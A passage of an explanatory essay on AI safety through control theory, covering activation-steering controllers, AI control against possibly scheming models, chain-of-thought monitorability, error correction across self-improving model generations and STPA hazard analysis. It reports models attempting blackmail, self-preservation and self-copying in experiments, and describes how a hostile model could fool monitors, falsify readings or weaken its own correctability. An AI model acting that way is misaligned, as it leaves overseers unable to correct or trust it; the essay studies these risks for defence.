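- The layers form a continuous flow instead of separate steps.
- The classifier's score varies smoothly.
- There is always some direction in which the score changes.
- Nothing limits how hard the controller can push.

Silvestre and colleagues note that a smooth function can approximate a classifier that isn't smooth. The last two assumptions are harder to meet in practice. If the last token gives the first only 1% of its attention, the first token has to move roughly a hundred times faster than with full attention. A classifier that scores almost everything close to 0 or 1 is nearly flat in most places, which also requires a very strong push. In a model with a few dozen layers, such a push would cause huge jumps between layers, and the continuous model is least accurate when the jumps are large. Silvestre and colleagues prove that a safe correction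 exists under these conditions, but they leave the design of the controller outside the paper's scope, so the result doesn't show how well a correction would work in a real model.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) trains classifiers on the model's activations, treats them as barrier functions, and computes a correction for each token as the model writes. This is more direct than working through a distant first token, but the classifiers define the safe region, so any errors in them carry over to it.

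### Tracking a set point and preventing harm

All these controllers steer towards or away from a feature that a researcher extracted from examples. If the toxic prompts are also shorter or angrier than the harmless ones, the steering vector will include length and anger. Feedback can't correct this, just as a thermostat can't correct a faulty thermometer. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* criticised the methods available around 2024 because their effects were unreliable and researchers mostly tested each one on its own dataset. The 2026 papers partly address the second problem by comparing many methods on shared benchmarks.

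Reaching the set point may not fix the behaviour either. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models away from their task and found that the models sometimes recovered mid-answer while the steering was still on. This happened in 3.8% of cases for Llama-3.3-70B and under 1% for smaller models. Recovery was desirable here, but it means that a model's later computation can counteract steering, and this might include steering meant to make the model safer.

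The error bounds and barrier theorems apply only to activations and classifier scores. The chatbot that tells a child to "take a bowl" would pass a toxicity classifier at every layer and every token. ReGuard's training signal at least came from simulated consequences, but these controllers receive no information about what happens after the text appears. Nguyen's and Skifstad's groups also used their controllers for the opposite purpose, making models comply with harmful requests.

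## The 2023 AI control proposal: assuming the system may be untrustworthy

In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, proposed that developers judge safeguards by whether they would hold if the model were trying to defeat them. Steering controllers, by contrast, treat a model's errors as unintentional faults.

### From good aims to acceptable results

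Alignment researchers try to give an AI system the aims its designers intended, while control researchers, in Greenblatt's sense, study whether the results stay acceptable if that fails. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Redwood Research argued that AI companies should make sure their safety measures prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if their models have the wrong aims and deliberately work against those measures.

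Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model's aims are badly wrong, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop such a model. The chance of both is then 2%. Better alignment lowers the first probability and better control lowers the second, so halving either one reduces the risk to 1%. A company that can't tell whether its model's aims are right can still improve its safeguards. But the chance that they would fail is hard to measure, because testing them on well-behaved models doesn't show whether they would stop a model with bad aims.

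The trip wires and trusted-policy limits in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) can also work whatever an agent's aims are, but the paper addresses accidents and does not require safeguards to withstand an agent that deliberately works against them.

Greenblatt discussed the name in *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a 2024 dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Redwood picked "control" because the word suggests a need for continued vigilance. A company could relax if its model were aligned, but if the model is merely controlled, the company is safe only while it keeps watching. Greenblatt feared that companies would confuse control with alignment.

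The term "AI control" is older than the 2023 proposal and used to be broader. The 2016 paper cites Christiano's AI control blog as a 2015 work. A post on that blog, *Scalable AI control*, defined AI control as getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. That definition includes what researchers now call alignment. By 2018 Christiano was using "alignment" for methods that avoid any difference in aims between AI systems and people, which excludes locking an AI in a secure box.

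Christiano also wanted methods that would keep working as AI systems became more capable, without a constant supply of new ideas. One example in the post is a system that learns to plan parties from a user who presses a button to reward good plans. This works as long as the user judges parties better than the system does. A world-class planner would have to produce the plan that looks best to the user, even if another plan would make a better party. The 2023 proposal has a more limited aim. Redwood argued that companies could meet its standard without fundamental breakthroughs, but only for the first AI systems useful enough to transform the economy or research.

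### Random and hostile disturbances

Control engineers distinguish a disturbance that is merely unpredictable from one that an opponent chooses. Let *x* be a system's deviation from its set point. At each step the controller removes half of the deviation, and a disturbance *w* adds or subtracts 1:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t)

If a coin toss decides the sign of *w*, the pushes partly cancel. Let *v* be the average of x² once the loop has settled. Then v = 0.25v + 1, so v = 4/3, and the typical deviation is √(4/3), or about 1.15.

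An opponent can choose +1 every time. The deviation then goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, just as the error did in the room with steady heat loss, and once it passes 1.9 it stays above 1.9. With random pushes, the deviation is equally likely in the long run to be anywhere between −2 and 2, so its size exceeds 1.9 in only 5% of steps.

The gap is wider if the harm adds up over time. Over 100 steps, the random deviations typically sum to about 20 in either direction, while the hostile ones sum to 198.

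The gap between the effects of random and hostile disturbances also widens if the controller corrects more slowly. If a fraction *a* of the deviation remains after each correction, random disturbances typically cause a deviation of 1/√(1 − a²), while hostile ones can cause a deviation of up to 1/(1 − a).

| Fraction left after each correction | Typical deviation, random pushes | Limit, hostile pushes |
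|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 100 |

An operator who had seen only random pushes might think the slowest of these loops rather loose but tolerable. The operator could not tell from its everyday record that pushes of the same size, all in one direction, could take it to 100.

*Robust control* is the branch of control theory in which controllers are designed for the worst disturbance within a stated bound. If no push is larger than B, the deviation in the first example never exceeds 2B, whatever pattern the pushes follow. The calculation of a car's safe set on a slippery road treated the disturbance as a worst-case opponent, which makes the problem a *dynamic game*. The result holds even if the opponent knows the controller's rule and responds to it.

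### Where the analogy fails

These guarantees need a value for B. Engineers can measure gusts of wind or the grip of a wet road, but nobody has a comparable figure for what a capable model could do. Without one, guaranteeing that the deviation stays below 2B sets no numerical limit on it. Bengio and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that techniques for putting numerical limits on risk, like those used for jet engines and nuclear reactors, can't yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

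Testing doesn't easily supply the missing figure. If a machine part survives 3,000 independent trials, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time under the same conditions. But if a model can tell when it is being tested, the conditions in testing and in use are not the same, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now often can tell. A dynamic game allows for an opponent that adapts, but only by choosing among moves the designer has listed. A capable model may learn how its overseers work and find a move that isn't on the list.

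The example also assumes that the controller can measure *x*. If the opponent could make every reading zero, the controller would correct nothing. The opponent's pushes would then raise the deviation by 1 at every step, to 100 after 100 steps, instead of to at most 2.

Developers can set part of the bound by limiting what a model can access. Bengio and colleagues' companion report on AI agents begins with *least privilege*, the security principle of giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever its aims. But permissions don't limit what it might persuade a person to do for it, and an agent with very little access is less useful.

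### Control in the Singapore agendas

Within a year and a half, AI control was on an international research agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025, came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Its control chapter lists "AI control" as a research area and describes it as safeguards that can monitor and intervene even while an untrusted system tries to subvert them.

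The same chapter cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics which roughly requires a controller to have at least as much variety as the system it controls. Suppose a system can be disturbed in 12 ways, the controller has three possible responses, and for any given response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. At best, the controller can reduce the number of possible outcomes to four. According to the agenda, human speed, attention and expertise therefore limit which AI systems people could control, even in principle.

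The law of requisite variety is less discouraging for the 2023 proposal if overseers ask only for acceptable results, because they then need fewer responses. For example, a controller that needs 12 responses to produce one exact outcome needs only three if any of four outcomes is acceptable. The overseers must still be able to tell which response the situation needs.

The 2026 edition has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its control chapter no longer uses the label "AI control", but it cites the 2023 paper twice. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have now seen models attempt blackmail, try to preserve themselves and try to copy themselves elsewhere, in controlled experiments and under specific circumstances. They treat these results as possible early warnings, which are weaker than evidence that models behave this way in ordinary use.

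They also identify a gap in plans to have AI systems watch other AI systems, since nobody has verified that the overseers themselves are aligned. This gap already matters because, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

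### Observability and monitorability

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (December 2026) defined *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Monitorability is close to observability in control theory, but the two differ in ways that matter for safety.

Observability concerns the system's whole internal state. Monitorability is a weaker requirement but harder to establish. An overseer can notice that an agent is doing something it shouldn't without reconstructing thousands of activations. But while an engineer can use the equations for a two-room house to work out whether one thermometer is enough to infer the temperature of both rooms, no such equations exist for a language model. Overseers also rely heavily on the model's *chain of thought*, the text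 in which it reasons before it answers or acts, so the model itself writes some of the evidence.

In May 2026 the institute warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless developers and others intervened. Its researchers have since tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while testing leading models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that oversight matters more because alignment remains unsolved.

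Developers expect the same trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI concluded, based on two measures they call imperfect, that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end this way of monitoring a model's reasoning.

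Monitoring works fairly well for now. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) reports that leading models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. Reading a model's reasoning caught more than watching its actions alone, and longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. This is compatible with the institute's findings, because monitorability can be adequate today and still be declining. A safeguard built on monitoring therefore needs fresh measurements for each new model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods, since every known form of oversight lets some misbehaviour through.

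### How much control can achieve

Habryka's most important objection in the 2024 dialogue was that AI systems may be far more competent at pursuing their own objectives than at any task people can get them to do. Greenblatt replied that control has to deal only with what a system can do for its own purposes, which might make matters easier, but he agreed that the gap could be a serious problem, especially if systems have vastly superhuman abilities.

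Habryka also questioned what comes after control. In his view, a company might get useful work from models it can't trust, but by default its safeguards will fail at some point as the models become more capable. Greenblatt accepted this, and both thought the time gained has to go into something more lasting, such as solving alignment, learning to control stronger systems, or making it easier for people to agree on how carefully to build AI.

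Greenblatt argued that AI systems would speed up this later work so much that researchers today could hardly compete with it. Habryka distrusted plans to get help from more capable AI first and work out the rest afterwards, because the new capabilities might speed up AI development more than safety research. Greenblatt agreed that companies need a plan in advance, and thought it would be even better to seriously restrict the growth of AI systems right away, if that were feasible.

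The alignment researcher John Wentworth also objected, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), that control draws effort to the wrong danger. Control research mostly addresses *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training and tests in order to gain power later. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that an early powerful system schemes successfully, but he expects most of the risk to come from later, much stronger systems. In the scenario that worries him most, a company asks an early system how to make superintelligence safe and believes its answer, which looks right but is subtly wrong. Safeguards against hostile models would not catch the error because the model isn't hostile.

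If early scheming carried a 5% risk of catastrophe and mistaken safety work a 40% risk, halving the first would remove 2.5 percentage points of risk and halving the second would remove 20. These numbers are invented, and the actual dispute is about how large each risk is and how easily research could reduce it.

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, replied that control is one research direction and not a complete plan. He thought it clearly useful to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research, and Wentworth's argument did not convince him that control should get less than about a fifth of safety research effort. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their main disagreement, over how likely early scheming is and how hard it would be to fix, but had not debated it fully.

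Control could also help companies build more powerful AI sooner, by letting them use models they would otherwise consider too risky. Greenblatt acknowledged that this might make control research harmful overall, but noted that preventing a model from escaping doesn't obviously help anyone make it more capable. Bengio and colleagues likewise caution that methods for overseeing highly intelligent systems could also help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

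The earlier equation shows why control tends to weaken as capability grows. If the largest hostile push doubles from 1 to 2, the controller can keep the deviation within 2 only by removing the entire deviation at every step. If the push grows beyond 2, correcting the deviation afterwards can't keep it within that limit. Wentworth gives the example of a future model whose written reasoning is as long as the records of a simulated society. People could read only a tiny part of it, and even summarising it accurately would be a difficult research problem. Shlegeris expects control methods to reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models too, though he admits the phrase is vague.

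Shlegeris thinks the technical problem has become much more manageable for earlier systems. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that researchers now know of about 40 measures that would together probably remove most of the problem, and that none of them seems very hard. But he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies will have the time or willingness to carry out.

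## Keeping AI aligned while AI builds its successors

Safeguards that work for one model may not work for the next, and AI systems now do much of the work of building the next one. UK AISI describes a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. Without human intervention, this loop would be *recursive self-improvement*. It also notes that as AI systems do more of this work, each generation shapes the next more. A flaw in one model's aims could then carry over to its successors.

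### Steering instead of aiming

In February 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of the theory about this danger had left out feedback. That theory assumed that developers must give an AI exactly the right values before it starts to improve itself, because nobody could correct it later. Millidge agreed that such a plan would almost certainly fail, like planning every turn and press of the brake before driving to work, then driving with your eyes closed. But just as a driver who watches the road can manage with a much rougher plan, developers who kept measuring and correcting an AI's values would not need to start with perfect ones.

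The argument has several premises. Self-improvement will disturb an AI's values in unpredictable ways, and uncorrected errors will compound. The first model must be reasonably well aligned, because later corrections can't rescue a badly misaligned start. Millidge thought that models such as Claude might already be good enough. Such a model should also help its overseers, or at least not fight them. Finally, a controller can be much simpler than the system it controls, as a thermostat is simpler than the flow of heat through a house. This matters because the overseers of a very capable AI will probably be people and weaker AI systems. But the thermostat example supports this premise only if the AI does not work against its overseers, so the argument depends heavily on the AI's cooperation.

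Millidge asked for tests that developers can run quickly and often, and that cover as many as possible of the independent ways an AI's values could change. Developers hold the model's weights and own the computers it runs on, so in principle they can observe everything, but they can't yet interpret most of what they see. They can correct a model by retraining it, steering its activations or editing it directly. These methods have to be able to correct every kind of error that might arise, and developers have to know which way each one will change the model. Tests and corrections must also keep up with the AI's self-improvement. Developers can pause software after each round for as long as the tests take, which they couldn't do with a moving car.

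Readers of the essay replied that this leaves the hardest part undone, because nobody can state the set point for an AI's values precisely or reliably measure how far a model is from it. One reader added that if developers had such a measurement, they could train the model towards the target and would hardly need control theory. Another said that Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists. According to this reader, they expect the first AI to have the wrong goals already and to accept correction only while it is too weak to resist, rather than expecting a small error to grow from one AI to the next.

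### The loop Worley wants to restrict

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, has argued that closed-loop AI is itself the danger. An open-loop machine that makes paperclips carries out its plan and can't improve it when output falls short. Improving the machine takes a person, who can first ask whether it should be improved at all. A closed-loop machine can measure how well its actions work and change its own behaviour, so it may go far in the wrong direction before anyone can step in.

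Worley suggested restricting AI that can modify its own behaviour without a training process that involves a person, mainly systems that improve themselves or train other AI systems. Worley guessed that a moratorium on such systems would make people perhaps 20% safer, and acknowledged several problems with the idea. One reader objected that the safety would come from crippling the AI's abilities. Another pointed out that factories have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, under fixed limits on how far and how fast each setting may change. A workable rule would have to distinguish such controllers from AI that rewrites itself.

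Worley and Millidge mean different loops. In Worley's, the AI is the controller, measuring its own success and improving itself. In Millidge's, the AI is the controlled system, and its developers measure and correct its values. A laboratory can have either loop without the other. The person Worley wants to keep in the training process closes a slow version of Millidge's loop.

They still disagree about whether to let the AI's own loop run. Millidge thought a halt was very unlikely, given how much money companies had invested, and so looked for a way to steer the loop. Worley would restrict it even if that made AI somewhat less capable. They also disagree about whether AI may do the correcting. Millidge expected relatively simple AI systems to do some of it, whereas Worley's moratorium would cover an AI that retrains other AIs without human review, even to keep them aligned.

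### Ten generations of error

A small calculation shows what Millidge's loop can do and what it depends on. Let e(n) be the error in the values of generation *n*, in arbitrary units, and suppose each generation passes on its error enlarged by 20%. After ten generations, the error is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times its original size.

Now suppose that developers remove half of the measured error before each generation builds the next:

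e(n+1) = 1.2 × (e(n) − 0.5·e(n)) = 0.6·e(n)

The error is multiplied by 0.6 each generation, so only 0.6% of it remains after ten generations. The starting value hardly matters, as Millidge claimed.

Suppose instead that the tests always miss an amount *b*, perhaps because they don't cover some kind of bad behaviour. Developers then measure e(n) − b and remove half of that:

e(n+1) = 1.2 × (e(n) − 0.5·(e(n) − b)) = 0.6·e(n) + 0.6·b

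This settles at e = 1.5b. Removing all the measured error each time would still leave 1.2b, because the part the tests miss grows by 20% when passed to the next generation.

The blind spot may also grow. UK AISI has found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The table starts with an error of 1 and a blind spot of 0.2. In its last two columns, the blind spot grows by 20% per generation too.

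| Generation | No correction | Accurate tests | Tests miss 0.2 | Tests miss a growing amount | What those tests report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.24 | 0.005 |

When the blind spot grows, the developers see the error fall almost to zero, but the real error falls for three generations and then rises. By the tenth generation, it is larger than at the start.

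How often developers correct the error also matters. If they halve it accurately but only every second generation, it is multiplied by 1.2² × 0.5 = 0.72 over each two-generation cycle. The factor per cycle is 0.86 if they correct it every third generation, and 1.04 if they correct it every fourth, which means the error grows in the last case.

Nobody has measured how errors in values pass between generations of AI, and the 20% is invented. The equation also assumes gradual change. Another of Millidge's readers objected that an AI's values might instead change abruptly once it reaches a certain level of ability, in which case the earlier trend would not predict the change.

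### When corrections stop working

The analysis so far assumes that each correction removes a fixed share of the measured error. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) question that assumption. A safety test certifies how a system behaves now, but if the system can change how it learns, the test doesn't certify the learner it will become. They therefore require a self-modifying system to be *teachable*, meaning that after any changes it is allowed to make to itself, corrections still alter its later decisions in general, not only in the cases people corrected.

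Their simplest example is a learner that responds to both task reward and human corrections. Over many edits to itself, it reduces the weight it gives to corrections. It stays good at its task and may pass the usual tests. The training procedure still runs, but each correction has less effect. The system doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen, because corrections that reduce its reward are enough to favour such edits.

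In the generations example, the error grows whenever a correction removes less than a sixth of it, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. Suppose the tests are accurate and the first correction removes half of the error, but each later correction is a fifth weaker than the one before. The error falls from 1 to 0.30 by the fifth generation, so a company that tracked only its size would see five improvements in a row. The error then starts to rise, and by the tenth generation it is 0.42 and growing by more than 10% per generation.

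Repeated checking answers part of this objection. Millidge's loop tests every new generation, so it never relies on a certificate for an old one. But if each test measures only behaviour, developers will not discover that their corrections have weakened until the error has stopped shrinking. Wang and colleagues address a similar argument, that continual updates keep a system correctable. They point out that such updates guarantee only that a procedure runs.

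Developers can do better by also testing how well corrections work. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the system a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much it changes, or checking whether it can unlearn a behaviour within a set number of examples. In the example above, such a test would show the effect of a correction dropping from 50% to 40% after one generation, long before the error began to rise. Developers could then undo the change that caused the drop.

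This works only if the AI can't rewrite the test or the rule that rejects changes. Wang and colleagues therefore want to put that rule where the AI can't edit it, for example in an external approval system or in hardware. Even then, an AI that recognises the test might respond to corrections only during the test.

Their evidence is only illustrative. They trained a small classifier within a set limit, let another copy keep learning past it, and gave both the same correction. Before the correction, both were about 92% accurate on ordinary test data. The correction raised accuracy on related cases by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

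Systems that modify themselves already exist in limited forms. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of this work, describes a 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own weights over eight rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems. Smaller models either did not improve or made themselves worse.

### How much AI research AI now does

Most current evidence concerns AI that helps people build the next model. Anthropic reports several measures of its own in *When AI builds itself*.

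| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months before) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Better choice of next step than a researcher's | 51% of cases (November 2025) | 64% of cases (April 2026) |

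Claude models judged the results in the last two rows, and the last row covers only moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The company also reports that its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. OpenAI publishes an index of its models' ability to help improve AI. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 scored 57.9%. OpenAI hasn't released the full tasks or their weights, and the index doesn't measure whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement.

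*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study from outside the large companies, tested scientific judgement by giving models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert chose experiments for a separate coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

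That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. At the newer rate, it would grow 16-fold in a year. But the models' final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, which is 1.8-fold growth a year, and show no sign of accelerating.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 submissions for originality, and it found none with a truly new component. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so 40 hours may be too short for invention. Other tests do suggest that models trail human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gain. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' research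 proposals matched the broad directions of human work but fell far behind in concrete approaches.

The most direct estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check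 these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The time left for correction

Faster research shortens the time between generations, while testing and repair may take as long as before. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months, and developers need a year to test a model thoroughly and halve its error. They can then correct every second generation, and the error shrinks. If generations start to arrive every three months, developers can correct only every fourth one, and by the earlier calculation the error grows.

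METR's assessment took eleven weeks. If efficiency on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks kept doubling every three months, it would rise about 80% in that time, so the findings would partly describe models the company had already surpassed.

Even the speed of progress is hard to measure in time. Anthropic has set a warning threshold, which Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1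 to 2.9 times, so it is hard to tell whether the rate has doubled.

AI could also speed up the corrections. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

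Most alignment problems have no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. However, the experts had been able to see their scores, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance variation. Expert judgement is only a rough substitute for a score. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. If AI speeds up work with clear scores more than work without them, AI capabilities will advance faster than methods for checking AI systems' values.

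For now, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the full loop that Worley feared hasn't closed, but it may soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a better than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Until then, developers can do what Millidge recommended and stop after each generation until the tests are finished. A company that does so alone gives its rivals time to catch up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic wants a verifiable way of pausing AI development worldwide to be in place before recursive self-improvement arrives.

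## Companies and regulators as parts of the control loop

When a company decides whether to pause and finish its tests, its managers are the controllers, and pressure from rivals is one of the disturbances. Engineers in aviation and the chemical industry have studied this kind of control for decades, partly because disasters have happened in those industries even when the safety equipment worked.

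### An explosion without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she proposed a model of accidents that covers social and organisational causes as well as technical ones. Older methods trace an accident to a chain of failures, such as a cracked pipe followed by a stuck valve, so that engineers can break the chain. Leveson looks for the limits that somebody should have enforced, such as a maximum pressure, and asks why the controls did not enforce them.

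Her example in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming its reactors with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, because tests had once shown this. The catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded. Until the explosion, the protective devices had worked as designed.

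The people in charge also lacked information. The operators had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat. Managers relied on the operators to notice anything strange, but had not trained them for the restart. The changed catalyst had caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, yet the Moerdijk procedure stayed the same. Dutch inspectors made a few spot checks, but mainly confirmed that the company had the right documents. Leveson calls a controller's picture of the thing it controls its *process model*, and at Moerdijk this model was wrong at several levels.

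### Hazard analysis of a release decision

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. Name the *losses*, meaning anything of value that the people concerned refuse to lose, and the *hazards*, the states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances.
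2. Draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, or stop a safe one from taking effect.

For an AI company, one loss is serious harm to users. A hazard that could lead to this loss is that people can use a model with a dangerous fault. In a simple control structure, the company's leaders control the release team, which controls access to the model. Test results, testers' reports and usage logs flow back up. Courts and regulators sit above the company.

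In the third step, analysts ask the same four questions about every control action. The table compares the handbook's example of an aircraft's automatic brakes with an AI company's power to hold back a new model.

| How the action is unsafe | Automatic brakes | Holding back a model | Possible cause at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when needed | No braking on landing | The company releases a model that encourages users' delusions | No release test measures this |
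| Somebody takes it when it does harm | Braking during a normal take-off | The company delays an update that fixes a dangerous fault in the current model | Reviewers assume that waiting is always safe |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking too long after touchdown | The order comes after outside partners have received the model | Test results reach the leaders late |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed enough | The hold ends before the testers have finished | Managers fixed the launch date in advance |

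OpenAI's April 2025 sycophancy update fits the first row. An analyst who had worked through the table beforehand might have asked what would happen if testers noticed something the formal tests did not cover.

In STPA, an analyst can't dismiss an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail too. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities, so a company's leaders can use it to see how a release might go wrong, but they must decide on other grounds whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

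Leveson reports an unusually careful comparison of STPA with an older method at a fertiliser plant. Experienced teams used each method without knowing that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. The older method produced 436 recommended actions but didn't identify a missing valve function that had contributed to the fire. The STPA team found it with less than half the people and time. However, the comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson invented STPA.

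### What analysts have found in AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: an alert for blood infections in premature babies, a learning agent that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The four steps carried over with some changes. The main change was to allow for an AI system's place in the control structure to move. For example, an infection alert only informs a doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the alert in effect controls them.

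Several of the hazards Rismani and colleagues found arose between teams. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier, with no way to send questions or complaints back. They may also receive safety requirements too late to meet them before a release deadline. The researchers also found that retraining, updates or wider use can change what an AI system does faster than anyone adapts the safeguards. STPA doesn't usually consider this kind of cause because it was designed for machines with fixed abilities.

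*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that carry out hazard analysis. The hazards included unlogged calls to a language model and reports emailed with known errors still in them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses STPA with public registers of algorithms to map how organisations and rules control AI.

These studies show that analysts can find plausible hazards, but not that fewer accidents follow. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the method suits systems that learn their behaviour from examples, because these systems lack the written procedure an analyst would normally inspect. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts a list of prompts for tracing how people could lose control of an AI system. It covers only one simple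 control loop in a system already in operation, and leaves out self-improving AI and whether a company should deploy a more capable system at all.

### Ten layers from hardware to law

STPA borrows the diagrams of control theory but not its equations. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that AI alignment needs the equations as well. In Perrier's view, most alignment results are observations about particular models, which makes them hard to generalise or compare. Perrier also argues that researchers lack a common map of where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others, and proposes one with ten layers.

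| Layer | Example of a measurement | Example of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Power use and temperature | Slow the processors |
| 2. System software | Memory use, logs of program activity | Restrict what a program can access |
| 3. AI framework | Size of each training update | Cap updates that are too large |
| 4. Model architecture | Number of parameters | Remove parts of the network |
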